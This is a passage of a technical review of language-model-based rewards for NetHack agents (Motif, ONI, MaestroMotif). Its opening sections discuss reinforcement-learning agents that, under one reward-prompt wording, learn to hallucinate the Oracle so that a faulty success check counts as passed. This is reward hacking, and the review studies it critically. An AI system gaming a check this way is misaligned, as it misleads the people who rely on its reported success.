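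An agent can collect even a small reward like this from its first games, so the reward influences what the agent practises. An agent that often eats molds may find the trick by accident, and with further training it then explores the stairs in fewer games. If the reward favours doors and stairs a little more, the agent may get deep enough to find the real Oracle before it discovers the trick, and training will strengthen that behaviour instead.

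The wording of the prompt probably has little effect on performance in the score task, because an agent can earn points from kills, gold or depth. If a new prompt makes one of these slightly less attractive, the agent can make up the points from the others. Klissarov and colleagues also suggest that performance is robust to the wording when a task can be achieved in many ways. But for the reworded prompt on this task they report only the score, not the kills, depth and survival they used to compare agents elsewhere, so the wording may have changed how the agents played here too.

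The Oracle task is narrow because only one event counts as success, and the faulty check adds a second, very different way to trigger that event. The two prompts might have produced more similar agents on oracle-sober, the version that doesn't accept a hallucinated Oracle, but Klissarov and colleagues don't report results for the reworded prompt there. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents are this sensitive to wording on narrow tasks in general or only on tasks with a loophole.

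### How far the rewording result goes

In the LessWrong post, D'Oro writes that the misaligned behaviour "only emerges with some prompt wordings", and that engineers may hardly be able to predict whether a system like this one will behave as intended. The experiment shows that a harmless-looking prompt can lead to an agent that cheats, but not how common such prompts are. If the two prompts were a random sample of reasonable paraphrases, one case of cheating out of two would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99% for the share of paraphrases that lead to cheating.

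The prompt may not have caused the difference. Agents trained with the same reward can behave very differently from one random seed to the next, as the rates of pet killing show. Klissarov and colleagues give the number of seeds for their main experiments and for the steering experiments, but not for the prompt comparison. Their published instructions are to train one reward model and then use it to train the agent. If they did the same for each prompt here, chance in training the two reward models could also explain part of the difference. A control would be to label the pairs again with the default prompt, train a new reward model with a different seed, and check whether an agent trained with it still learns to hallucinate.

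Another problem is that the prompts differ in at least six ways, some of which change the instructions as well as the wording. The result therefore can't show which difference mattered, or whether a true paraphrase, such as one that only replaced "description" with "message", would have had any effect.

All the labels in these prompt experiments came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, released in 2023. A later model might answer more consistently across wordings, or might be just as sensitive to them. Zheng and colleagues reran Motif on the Oracle task with Llama 3.1, but they used the default prompt wording and reported the agents' success rates but not how they succeeded. A first check on the original result would take much less work. The labels for both prompts are public and cover the same pairs, so anyone could count how often the two sets disagree and see whether the disagreements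 involve corpses, doors or stairs.

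## ONI: learning the reward while the agent plays

Motif's reward model learns from recorded games played by agents that were trained on the score. Zheng and colleagues object that Motif therefore needs the kind of reward it is meant to supply. Designers usually add an intrinsic reward because the task's own reward is too rare to learn from, but to get recordings for Motif, they first need another reward frequent enough to train a varied set of players. In NetHack, the score provides that reward. Even on the Oracle task, which gives reward only for reaching the Oracle, Motif's data comes from agents trained on the score.

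ONI sends messages from the agent's own games to the annotator instead of using the recordings, and trains the reward model on the labels while the agent is still learning. Zheng and colleagues released the work in 2024 and published it in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2025.

### What the recordings cost

Zheng and colleagues count one billion steps for Motif's recordings, on top of the two billion that the new agent trains for. But that covers only one recorded agent. Klissarov and colleagues trained ten, so the recordings took ten billion steps in all. They reused the recordings for every task, but someone who wanted a single agent would need all ten billion steps just to make the recordings.

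The objection matters less if recordings are available from elsewhere. Motif could have used the public collection of human NetHack games, but for a new game or a robot there may be no recordings at all. Recordings of very weak players may not be enough either. Motif collapsed when trained on data from the lowest-scoring games, though that test also left few labelled pairs.

Earlier researchers avoided recordings by asking the annotator about every observation, but they worked on tasks that an agent can learn from relatively few observations. ONI's annotator handles about 12 messages per second, so it would need more than five years to annotate two billion.

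### Labelling without stopping the game

Zheng and colleagues built ONI on Sample Factory, the software that also trained Motif's agents. It runs several processes at once. Some run 480 copies of the game, some choose the actions, and one updates the agent's network. On a single Nvidia A100 graphics card and 48 processor cores, this set-up plays about 32,000 steps per second.

ONI adds an annotator on a separate machine, a process that sends it messages, a table that stores the labels, and code that updates the reward model. The agent keeps playing with whatever reward is available, without waiting for any of these, and new labels take effect when they arrive. The system still runs at about 30,000 steps per second when it isn't training a reward model, and at 26,000 when it is.

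The annotator is Llama 3.1 8B, running on its own A100. A training run of two billion steps takes 19 to 20 hours, during which the annotator labels about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of what the agent sees. Most screens have no message and common messages need only one label, so this small share is less of a problem than it sounds.

The annotator always labels the newest unlabelled message first. When the agent begins to reach the third level, for example, messages from there go to the front of the queue, and older ones may never get a label unless they come up again. Zheng and colleagues chose this order for simplicity and suggest that a later system could pick the messages for which the reward model's predictions are least certain.

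At the start of training, the agent plays almost at random, so the annotator sees what a very bad player would see. This is still useful, because even a bad player sometimes opens a door or kills a newt. Once those events earn a reward, the agent causes them more often, survives longer and runs into messages that a random player would rarely see. The recordings improve along with the agent, so nobody has to supply good ones in advance. The drawback is that the reward keeps changing. A message may earn nothing for the first hour and something afterwards, and PPO has to adapt the policy to these changes.

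The reward model could also overfit the few labels it has early on, so ONI updates it only a few times whenever new labels come in until 25,000 have arrived. After that, ONI trains the model continuously.

It is unclear how many different messages the annotator labels. When ONI labels single messages, it skips any that already have a label, so 810,000 labels should cover nearly as many distinct messages. But the version that compares pairs without repeats found only about 70,000. Its agent failed to learn and so probably saw less of the game, which could explain part of the gap. A message might also enter the queue several times before its first label comes back.

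### Three ways to turn labels into a reward

Zheng and colleagues tried three versions of the reward. The simplest, which they call retrieval, stores the annotator's yes-or-no labels and looks them up. If $\mathcal{H}(m)$ is the stored label for message $m$, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, the reward is

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{H}(m) & \text{if } m \text{ has a label} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

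This version has no reward model, so it can't say anything about a message the annotator hasn't labelled.

The classification version uses the same labels to train a small network, which reads the message letter by letter and estimates the probability $p_\phi(m)$ that the annotator would call it helpful. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the estimate exceeds a threshold $\eta$, normally 0.5:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}\bigl[p_\phi(m) > \eta\bigr]$$

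The ranking version compares pairs and uses the same loss as Motif. It has no finished dataset to normalise the scores with, so it uses a running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, computed over the agent's experience so far:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}\bigl[z_t(m) > 0\bigr]\, z_t(m), \qquad z_t(m) = \frac{r_\phi(m) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

This threshold can be much more lenient than Motif's median. If 85% of the agent's screens are blank, the blank message scores −0.5, and the other screens average 0.5, the running mean is −0.35. A message that scores −0.3 then earns a small reward, although it is well below the average for messages with text.

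All three versions divide the result by the cube of the episodic count, as Motif does. An invented example shows how they differ:

| Event | Retrieval | Classification | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 3 gold pieces, labelled helpful | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Finding 300 gold pieces, not yet labelled | 0 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Bumping into a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier can recognise the second message because it resembles the first, but it gives both the same reward. Only ranking can give a higher reward to the larger find, provided the annotator has preferred similar messages often enough for the model to learn the difference.

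Zheng and colleagues scaled the task's own reward as in Motif and tuned the weight on the intrinsic reward. For the classifier, this weight was 0.1 on the score task, so the first appearance of a helpful message gave as much reward as one point of score. On the other tasks it was 0.4, and reaching the goal gave as much reward as 1,250 helpful messages, before discounting. Both yes-or-no versions needed a larger weight where the task's reward was rare. The ranking version was less sensitive and used 0.05 on every task.

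### What the annotator reads

The ranking version uses Motif's default prompt. For the yes-or-no versions, Zheng and colleagues wrote a new prompt that shows the model a single message. It asks the model to describe NetHack, analyse the message in one sentence, and then write FOO if the message is extremely helpful or BAR if it is unhelpful, neutral or lukewarm. This strict standard partly serves the same purpose as Motif's median cut, because it gives a mildly good event the same label as a bad one.

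The new prompt also gives the annotator more help than Motif's did. It repeats the default hints about score, monsters, gold and stairs, and adds four examples with the right answers. The answer is FOO for killing a goblin and reaching experience level 4, for finding five gold pieces, and for hearing someone count money. It is BAR for a closed door.

ONI doesn't need access to the score, but the people who wrote its prompt knew roughly what the score counts. The answer to the objection about Motif still holds, because writing a few sentences is much easier than building a reward that an agent can learn from. But ONI's results provide little evidence about games whose designers can't describe good play.

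### How ONI compares with Motif

Zheng and colleagues trained every agent for two billion steps and averaged the results over five seeds. They tested on the score task, the level-3 and level-4 staircases and the Oracle, and reran Motif for comparison. The classifier matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it was behind but still did well. The classifier had a modest but consistent lead over retrieval, which was often close. All three versions did far better than the agent trained only on the task's reward wherever that reward was rare.

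Zheng and colleagues kept the Oracle task for completeness, although they knew that agents could pass it in unintended ways. They don't report how their agents passed it, so Motif's agents may have led because they were better at finding the Oracle or only because they were better at hallucinating her.

Zheng and colleagues also trained agents on the intrinsic reward alone. They measured experience level, depth, gold, and the number of different locations explored, and the classifier beat Motif on three of the four. This is the fairest test of the objection, because in a game without a score Motif would have had no recordings to learn from, while ONI could have run unchanged.

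The ranking version did not perform significantly better than the classifier, although it can express finer distinctions. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the tasks come too early in the game, before the messages become varied, for those distinctions to matter. That would also explain why a simple table of labels does so well, since good messages such as "You find a hidden passage" recur often.

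In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about labelling single messages. They compared several ways of getting rewards from language models in four kinds of environment, including NetHack with Motif's set-up. Asking the model to rate one observation from 0 to 5 worked nearly as well as asking for preferences on easy web tasks, but much worse in NetHack. ONI's yes-or-no question may be easier to answer consistently than a six-point rating, and ONI's prompt contains worked examples, which the rating prompt lacked. Neither team tested these explanations, so ONI's results alone don't show that comparing pairs is unnecessary.

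The same study gives some independent support for labelling during training. Klissarov and colleagues replaced the episodic count with a prompt that showed the annotator two sequences of observations and steered it away from repetitive ones. This worked about as well as the count, but only when the annotator labelled the agent's current games. With labels collected in advance, performance collapsed, probably because the agent's behaviour changed and the labels no longer fitted it.

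Motif avoids this collapse with the count and a fixed reward model, and ONI also keeps the count. On the tasks with an extrinsic reward, ONI's online labels mostly matched Motif's but didn't beat them. So with the count in place, the main benefit of labelling online is that it doesn't require recordings.

All these agents also played the Monk, one of NetHack's 13 starting characters. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), which trains NetHack agents for 30 billion steps, notes that most earlier work in this line, including Motif and ONI, uses only this character. A Monk fights well without weapons, so an agent can do well early on without learning to equip anything. In the paper's own runs, scores for the Ranger and the Archaeologist were significantly lower. The methods ranked in the same order, but ONI wasn't one of those tested.

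### How many labels ONI needs

If labeling 0.04% of observations is enough, labeling even fewer might be too. Zheng and colleagues first tried more labels, giving the annotator four V100 cards instead of one. This roughly doubled the number of labels but didn't significantly change performance on the score or Oracle tasks. They infer that many of the labels are redundant.

They then kept a random 10% or 1% of the labels. At 1%, retrieval got much worse, while the classifier performed about as well as before. If the full run produced 810,000 labels, the classifier learned from about 8,100. Motif needed around 100,000 labelled pairs in its own test, but the numbers aren't directly comparable, since a pair involves two messages and the yes-or-no prompt contains examples.

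Retrieval probably fails because of the rarer messages. A message whose label is thrown away can go back into the queue the next time the agent sees it, so a common message gets many chances. If each label has a 1% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives after 100 tries is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A message that the agent sees only a few times will almost certainly stay unlabelled and earn no reward. The classifier can still reward it if it resembles something in the table. For example, if killing a newt and killing a jackal are labelled as helpful, the classifier should also recognise killing a gecko as helpful.

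Zheng and colleagues got similar results with several values of the threshold $\eta$ and with the estimated probability itself as the reward. The classifier's estimates end up close to 0 or 1, so nearly any threshold divides the messages in the same way. The researchers think the estimates are this extreme because each message gets exactly one label, so the classifier is never trained on conflicting labels for the same message. In Motif, by contrast, inconsistent answers help determine the distance between two scores.

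The annotator labels each message only once, so if it mislabels one, retrieval uses the wrong label for the rest of the run. They didn't measure the effect of such mistakes. The classifier may correct them from similar messages, although its estimates near 0 and 1 suggest that it mostly reproduces the labels it was given.

### Small and large annotators

Zheng and colleagues chose the small Llama 3.1 for ONI after they reran Motif's code and found that the 70-billion-parameter version did no better. Model size had mattered with Llama 2 in 2023.

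Both results can be true if judging early messages requires only a certain level of knowledge, which the small Llama 2 lacked. ONI's success with a table of yes-or-no labels supports this explanation, because it shows that these tasks don't need fine judgements.

With only five runs on each side, the rerun could have missed a moderate advantage for the larger model, because a standard t-test would find a difference significant at the 5% level only if the two averages were about 1.5 standard deviations apart. The rerun also left out the level-3 staircase, where Klissarov and colleagues had found the clearest effect of model size. Running the small Llama 2 in the same set-up would show whether the newer model or some other change in the experiment closed the gap.

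A larger annotator would label more slowly, but ONI could probably use one many times slower, because the classifier did nearly as well with one label in a hundred. A larger model might be worth using for goals that are harder to judge than general progress.

### Gold against combat

The word-similarity reward, which nearly matched Motif without using a language model, adapts an earlier method called ELLM. ELLM has a language model propose goals and rewards the agent for events that resemble them, which would need a call to the model at every step. Zheng and colleagues replaced the language model with FastText, a stored table that gives words with similar uses similar lists of numbers. They called the result ELLM-BoW, for "bag of words".

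If $v(m)$ is the sum of the lists for all the words in a message and $v(g)$ the same for the written goal, the reward is

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{1}{N(m)^3}\cdot\frac{v(m)\cdot v(g)}{\lVert v(m)\rVert\,\lVert v(g)\rVert}$$

The second factor is the cosine of the angle between the two sums, which is close to 1 when the words are similar. Zheng and colleagues also tried a neural network that encodes whole sentences, but it cut the speed from 28,000 steps per second to 1,400, even when they could store the encodings. At that speed, two billion steps would take more than 16 days instead of about 20 hours.

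In the 2024 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues, however, a similarity reward did worst of the types tested. The disagreement may be because they used a sentence encoder and averaged results over very different environments.

The formula explains why the agents that Zheng and colleagues trained on two opposite goals, gold without fighting and fighting without gold, behaved almost identically. Adding up word lists ignores word order, so "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold" have the same sum, and any message would earn the same reward under both. The experiment used two of Motif's steering sentences, which are longer and don't match word for word, but both mention gold, monsters and combat, and the word "never" is just one more item in the sum.

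In the same test, ONI's agents concentrated on gold or combat as prompted. The paper's text attributes this result to retrieval, but the plot is labeled as the classifier's.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because Zheng and colleagues also changed the answers in the annotator's worked examples to suit each goal. Finding five gold pieces became BAR in the combat prompt, and killing the goblin became BAR in the gold prompt. These examples showed the annotator how to label the two kinds of event that the test measured, while the word-similarity reward had only the goal sentence. Motif's steered agents are better evidence that a language model can follow a goal sentence alone, since their prompts had no examples.

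## MaestroMotif: a separate reward for each skill

ONI, like Motif, gives the agent one reward for the whole game, but some goals don't fit into one reward. For example, a user might want the hero to visit the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and then travel to the Oracle's level. MaestroMotif, which Klissarov and colleagues released in 2024 and presented at ICLR 2025, trains several skills, each with its own Motif reward. A language model then writes a short program that switches between them.

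Suppose the entrance to the Mines is on level 3. The hero should first go down to level 3 and take the side staircase. After the meal, the hero should climb back to level 3, which would have undone its progress earlier, and take the main staircase down. Motif's reward depends only on the current message and how often it has appeared, so the reward for a staircase is the same at every stage.

A reward function that tracked what the hero had already done could reward each stage in turn. But a single policy would still have to learn a sequence lasting thousands of steps, and it would get no practice at the later stages until it had mastered the earlier ones.

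### What a skill is

MaestroMotif uses a formal definition of a skill that Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999 under the name "option". A skill $\omega$ has three parts:

$$\omega = (\mathcal{I}_\omega,\ \pi_\omega,\ \beta_\omega), \qquad \mathcal{I}_\omega: \mathcal{S} \to \{0,1\}, \quad \pi_\omega: \mathcal{S} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}), \quad \beta_\omega: \mathcal{S} \to \{0,1\}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of game states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The start condition $\mathcal{I}_\omega$ equals 1 in states where the skill may begin. The policy $\pi_\omega$ gives the probability of each action while the skill runs, and the stop condition $\beta_\omega$ equals 1 when the skill should end. Because much of NetHack's state is hidden, the policies in the experiments also have memory.

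A higher-level policy, called the policy over skills, picks one of the available skills based on the current state and a task described in words. That skill controls the hero until its stop condition holds, and then the policy over skills picks the next one. If a skill lasts 50 steps on average, a game of 3,000 steps needs about 60 of these choices, so a task with several stages becomes a fairly short plan.

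### Building the skills in four phases

Klissarov and colleagues chose five skills and described each in a sentence or two. These descriptions go into the same slot in the annotator's prompt that Motif used for its playing hints.

| Skill | What the annotator should prefer | What it should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverer | Fighting monsters and finding gold or scrolls on the current level | Changing level, dropping what it finds |
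| Descender | Going down, urgently | Staying on the same level or going up |
| Ascender | Going up a level | Staying on the same level |
| Merchant | Negotiating with shopkeepers and selling to them | Stealing from shops |
| Worshipper | Using altars to learn whether items are cursed or blessed | Using altars mainly to pray |

The skill descriptions partly complement each other. The Discoverer shouldn't drop items it finds, so the Merchant has something to sell. Every skill's prompt also includes an instruction for the annotator to "categorically refuse to anger or displease your god". The researchers may have added this rule because the agent can pray in these experiments, and praying too often in NetHack angers the god.

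The annotator labels pairs of observations separately for each skill, and MaestroMotif trains a reward on each set of labels with Motif's preference loss. Like Motif, it then applies a threshold and a count of repeats to the scores. The threshold is the 85th percentile (95th for the Discoverer) instead of the median, so only the observations that best fit a skill are rewarded. The count covers the last 20 steps instead of the whole game.

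Klissarov and colleagues shortened the count because a short memory is easier to build in other environments than a full one. The shorter count should also help a skill such as the Descender, because the agent can now earn the full reward for the message about going down a staircase on every level.

The drawback is weaker protection against loops. An agent that steps on and off the same square sees the same observation about ten times in 20 steps, which cuts the reward to a thousandth, but a loop of 25 steps would earn the full reward every time. The stop conditions limit this problem because a skill earns no more reward after it ends.

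A reward specifies what a skill should do but not when, so Klissarov and colleagues used a second, larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, to write Python functions for the start and stop conditions. Only the Merchant and the Worshipper needed start conditions. Their function takes the characters and colours around the hero and the number of items the hero carries, and checks whether a shopkeeper or an altar is in view.

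The stop function receives the name of the running skill, how long it has run, and the hero's current and previous depth. The prompt also asks for an override that ends any running skill when the Merchant or the Worshipper can start.

**Code that alternates skills in training.** The same model then wrote a policy over skills to use during training. Its instructions were to have the hero fully explore each of the first few levels, work down to a maximum depth, climb back to the first level, and repeat, unless a shop or an altar interrupts. The resulting program calls the Discoverer on each new level, then the Descender or the Ascender, depending on the current direction.

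The first draft of such a program is often wrong, so the language model also writes a test that simulates the hero's changes of level and prints which skill the program picks on each turn. The model reads this printout and, if it judges the strategy wrong, rewrites the program, up to three times. This improved results for the 405-billion-parameter model but made no significant difference for smaller ones. The test uses a simplified dungeon, so a program can pass it and still fail in the real game.

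Finally, PPO trains the policies for all five skills together while the program switches between them. Each skill learns only from its own reward and only while it is running. The agent never receives a score or task reward.

The five skills share a single neural network, the CDGPT5 design with one extra input that identifies the running skill. Klissarov and colleagues also tried a common design in which each skill has its own output layer on top of a shared network, but performance collapsed. They suspect that the skills' updates interfered with one another because the skills run at very different rates, with the Discoverer running almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper.

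### What the annotator needed to see

Motif's annotator compared only messages. In early experiments with MaestroMotif, messages alone didn't give the annotator enough context to produce rewards that matched each skill. A message such as "You kill the newt!" is a good sign for the Discoverer on any level, but annotating for the Ascender requires information about whether the hero has gone up.

Klissarov and colleagues therefore added two of the hero's statistics, the dungeon level and the experience level. They also showed the annotator how the current state differed from the state 100 steps earlier. Without that difference, the annotator can't tell whether a hero on dungeon level 3 came from level 2 or level 4. They give the example of a hungry hero, whose condition has worsened if the hero was full before but improved if the hero was fainting. The difference gives the annotator and the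 reward model a short history without 100 screens of text.

The annotator was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which gave a usable answer for about 98% of pairs, compared with about 90% for Llama 2 in Motif.

The observations came from games played by a Motif agent and from the human games in *Dungeons and Data*. People reach shops, altars and deeper levels far more often than the Motif agent does, and the Merchant's reward model can hardly learn to recognise a sale from recordings that contain no sales. Like Motif, MaestroMotif needs only the screens from these games.

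Klissarov and colleagues removed these additions one at a time. Without the statistics, performance fell to almost 30% of the full system's. It fell by a similar amount when they kept the statistics but removed the difference, and the human games were also necessary for full performance. So the method still starts from a written sentence, but its results depend on people choosing which parts of the game state the annotator sees. Anyone using MaestroMotif in another game would have to make that choice again.

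### From a written task to a program

Once the skills are trained, a new task needs no further training. The user describes the task, and the 405-billion-parameter model writes a new policy over skills. The model uses about 9,000 tokens (pieces of words) for the average program, including its reasoning and revisions. This costs about three cents at the price Klissarov and colleagues quote, $3 per million tokens.

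MaestroMotif includes the program for Discovery Hunger, the task with the Mines, the meal and the Oracle. The program uses two flags to track whether the hero has explored the Mines and whether it has eaten. Until the first flag is set, the program steers the hero towards the Mines. It then runs the Discoverer there to find food, returns to the main branch, and calls the Descender until the hero reaches level 9, the deepest level where the Oracle can be.

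The program can't specify which staircase the Descender takes. If the hero goes down the main staircase instead of the one to the Mines, the program detects the wrong branch, calls the Ascender, and tries again. But the hero comes back up right beside the wrong staircase, so a Descender that heads for the nearest way down could repeat the mistake.

The second detail is that the printed program sets the flag for eating when it calls the Discoverer for the second time, without checking that the hero has eaten anything. Klissarov and colleagues had the language model write further code to read the values of such flags from the game, and that code may supply the missing check.

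### Results without task-specific training

The benchmark has three groups of tasks, all from the early part of the game. In the navigation tasks, the hero has to reach the Gnomish Mines, Minetown or Delphi, the Oracle's level. Klissarov and colleagues chose Delphi in place of the NLE's Oracle task. Because the goal is a place, an agent shouldn't be able to complete the task by hallucinating on the first level.

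The interaction tasks involve shops and altars, where players learn about their items. An unfamiliar wand may be a wand of death or nearly useless, and a shopkeeper's offer helps tell which because it depends on the wand's price. An altar reveals whether an item is blessed, cursed or neither, and using a cursed item can be fatal. The tasks measure how many items the agent sells, gets a price offer for, and checks at an altar.

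Klissarov and colleagues compared MaestroMotif with four other agents. One was a language model that chose the actions itself, using ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. The other three were trained by reinforcement learning separately for each task, which took several GPU-days per task. One learned from a Motif reward, one from a reward based on how similar the game's text was to the task description, and one from the task's own reward plus the score.

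| Task | MaestroMotif | Language model as player | Motif, trained per task | Text similarity, trained per task | Task reward plus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 0.1% | 9% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Delphi | 29% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sales | 0.66 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Items with a price offer | 0.47 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Items checked at an altar | 1.60 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

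The first three rows are success rates, and the last three are average counts. MaestroMotif's results are averages over nine pairings of three trained skill sets with three generated programs. The pairings aren't fully independent, because several share the same skills, but the differences are far larger than the reported standard errors. For MaestroMotif's navigation results, those errors are below two percentage points.

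MaestroMotif's advantage on the interaction tasks is weaker evidence that it can recombine skills than its advantage on the other tasks. It didn't train on the exact interaction tasks, but its Merchant skill had trained to sell to shopkeepers and its Worshipper skill to check items at altars. These tasks therefore mostly measure what two of the five skills were built to do, and the same researchers chose both the skills and the tests. The navigation tasks depend more on the program, because no skill has a reward for reaching Delphi or Minetown.

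The composite tasks are a better test:

| Task | What the hero must do | MaestroMotif |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Exit | Move between the first three levels until the hero has 20 gold pieces and has defeated 25 monsters, then try to quit the game | 24.8% |
| Level Up & Sell | Stay on the first level until experience level 4, then sell an item to a shopkeeper and survive another 300 steps | 7.1% |
| Discovery Hunger | Find the Mines, eat there after getting hungry, then reach Delphi | 7.9% |

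The language model playing the game directly, Motif and the text-similarity agent each scored 0% on all three tasks. A program can handle the logic of these tasks with a few variables, while an agent with a single reward has to discover the whole sequence of steps by trial and error.

MaestroMotif still fails most of the time, and the navigation results suggest why. It reaches the Mines in 46% of games and Delphi in 29%, so if the two were independent, it would reach both in about 13%. Discovery Hunger also requires a longer journey and a meal at the right time, so its 7.9% success rate is not surprising. Each added stage is another chance to fail, and a better program can't make up for skills that often get the hero killed.

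MaestroMotif's prompts also contain a lot of advice. For Discovery Hunger, the prompt explains how the two branches connect, that the Discoverer can find food in the Mines, and that the hero should hurry to the Oracle afterwards. To check whether this advice explained the gap, Klissarov and colleagues gave the same information, including the skill descriptions and generated code, to Motif and to the language model that played directly. Neither had skills to carry out the advice, and it helped them little. The language model reached the Mines in 0.3% of games instead of 0.1%, while Motif stayed at 9% for the Mines and got 1.7% instead of 2% for Delphi.

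This control covers only the information in the prompts. The printed program also takes as input the number of the level with the Mines' entrance, which a player starting a new game doesn't know. If that number came from the game's internal data rather than the agent's exploration, it would give MaestroMotif some help that a human player lacks.

#### Agents that maximise the score

Klissarov and colleagues also used the navigation and interaction tasks to test agents built to get a high score, including one that learned by imitating an expert. They plot the results without printing the numbers, and report that these agents scored many points but rarely did any of the things the tasks measure. The imitating agent failed even though it had more actions available than MaestroMotif.

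These agents were given no information about the tasks, so the comparison doesn't measure how well they could have learned them. It does support the view that the score is a poor guide to progress, since good human players routinely visit Delphi and check items at altars.

### Why the skills had to learn together

Klissarov and colleagues tested whether the alternating program was necessary by training each skill in separate games. Most skills then failed to increase their own rewards, and performance on the benchmark dropped sharply.

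The Merchant shows the problem most clearly. If it trains alone, every game starts on the first level, usually far from any shop. Before it can earn a reward for a sale, it has to collect something to sell, find the stairs, survive, and come across a shopkeeper, with no reward for any of these steps. The same obstacle stopped agents trained on the task reward from learning to reach level 3.

When the skills train together, the Discoverer collects items and the Descender reaches new levels. The program calls the Merchant only once a shopkeeper is in view, so the Merchant practices almost entirely in shops. It therefore has much less to learn and gets its first rewards much sooner.

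The skills improve in an order that nobody planned. Early in training, the hero rarely survives long enough to see a shop, so the Merchant hardly ever runs. As the Discoverer and the Descender improve, the hero reaches shops and altars more often, and the two rarer skills begin to improve too. Klissarov and colleagues call this an emergent skill curriculum, and their training curves show the basic skills improving before the complex ones.

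Joint training also prepares the skills for the situations in which they will later be used. In a composite task, the Ascender may take control when the hero is wounded and deep in the Mines. If it had trained alone, it would always have started on the first level, where there is nowhere useful to climb.

Training several parts of an agent together is usually difficult because each part has to adapt while the others change. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning with skills, lists this as one of the field's main difficulties and suggests fixing some parts in advance, for instance by having a language model define the rewards. MaestroMotif fixes the rewards, the start and stop code, and the training program in advance, so only the five policies change during training.

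But fixed parts can't improve as the agent does. The MaestroMotif paper suggests that the program could adapt during training, for example by choosing which skill to practise, or could learn from records of real games instead of a simulated test.

### What people still have to supply

In what Klissarov and colleagues call AI-assisted skill design, a person describes the skills and an AI system turns the descriptions into working policies. This avoids the laborious work of writing reward functions and programming the policies by hand. In NetHack, though, people still had to know which skills matter, which ones should interrupt others, how to alternate them in training, and how the dungeon's branches connect.

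In MaestroMotif's NetHack experiments, the researchers described what each skill should do, and the language model worked out how to reward and schedule the skills. The results therefore don't show whether the model could have chosen a good set of skills. The 2025 survey nevertheless discusses MaestroMotif among methods for discovering skills, and its summary of the algorithm has the language model write the descriptions.

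The survey describes the method favourably, and three of its six authors, Klissarov, Precup and Machado, also worked on MaestroMotif. It credits feedback from language models with producing rewards subtle enough for this kind of agent, and names the quick recombination of skills as the main benefit. The experiments support the claim about recombination better than the claim about rewards. They tested text similarity only as a single reward for a whole task, not as a way to train the five separate skills.

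In the survey, Klissarov and colleagues also explain that a hierarchy of skills is worth building only if the agent will use the skills many times, because discovering and training them takes computation. MaestroMotif meets this condition well because it trains its skills once, and each new task then costs a few cents, while the other trained agents needed several GPU-days per task. The advantage would be smaller for a single task, such as reaching the Mines.

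The main limit is that an agent can do only what its skills allow. According to the survey, any set of skills can rule out the best way of playing, and a badly chosen set can make learning slower than having no skills. MaestroMotif has no skill for putting on armour, fleeing from a fight or choosing between two staircases. If a task needs one of these, no program can produce it reliably from the five skills, so someone has to describe a new skill and repeat the training.

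Another restriction is that a skill, once started, normally runs until its stop condition holds, even if the situation has changed. The survey describes a remedy from 1999, which is to interrupt a skill whenever another choice has a higher expected value. With fixed skills, this never makes the agent worse. But it requires estimates of those values, and MaestroMotif's higher-level policy is a program that doesn't compute them. Its prompt includes an instruction to interrupt a skill when a shop or an altar appears, but none for when the hero is close to death.

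In a later NetHack experiment, Cupiał and colleagues wrote 78 skills by hand, had a language model choose among them, and removed one family of skills at a time. Agents that could use only skills did much worse without the exploration and navigation family, which includes skills for using stairs. Agents that could also press individual keys generally lost less, because they could sometimes use keys to do what the missing skill would have done. MaestroMotif's program can choose only from its five skills, so it can't make up for a missing skill this way.

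## Language models that play NetHack themselves

Motif and MaestroMotif both use a small network to choose key presses, on the assumption that a language model is better at judging NetHack play than at playing the game itself. In 2023 there was little evidence for that assumption.

Klissarov and colleagues tried a language model as the player, and it made no progress. They describe the attempt in only a few sentences of an appendix, without reporting a score or describing the prompt. They argue that Motif is appealing because it avoids long work on prompts, since people without expertise could write its prompts.

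They followed the approach of Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft by writing and reusing code. They don't say whether their NetHack player could do the same or had to choose single keys. Later results suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

### Judge and player on the same score

In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues made a fuller comparison in a study that also tested ways of getting rewards from language models. They used the same NetHack game score to evaluate a language model that chose actions and an agent trained on a language model's preferences.

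The language model playing the game was GPT-4o, a better model than the open Llama 3 used as the annotator. The player's prompt combined written reasoning, example solutions and rounds of self-criticism, while the annotator's had only written reasoning. The player still did badly in NetHack. It matched the preference-trained agent only on a set of web tasks, where each action accomplishes a lot.

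To find out why, they gave the language model two kinds of multiple-choice question. In one, it saw the current screen and an action and had to choose between the true next screen and a random one. In the other, it saw two successive screens and had to pick the action that connected them. The model did relatively poorly on both, where guessing would give 50%. This fits Motif's premise, because an annotator never has to choose an action.

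The comparison is still confounded by training. The preference-trained agent had practised the game at length, while GPT-4o had never trained on it, so GPT-4o could do worse even if its judgment were equally good. Klissarov and colleagues also allowed only the environment's basic actions, to keep the comparison even across very different tasks, so GPT-4o had no shortcuts for routine work such as walking to a door.

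### BALROG and its measure of progress

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) tests many language models as players in six games. A person can learn the easiest in seconds, and the hardest is NetHack. Another is MiniHack, a collection of small tasks built on NetHack's rules.

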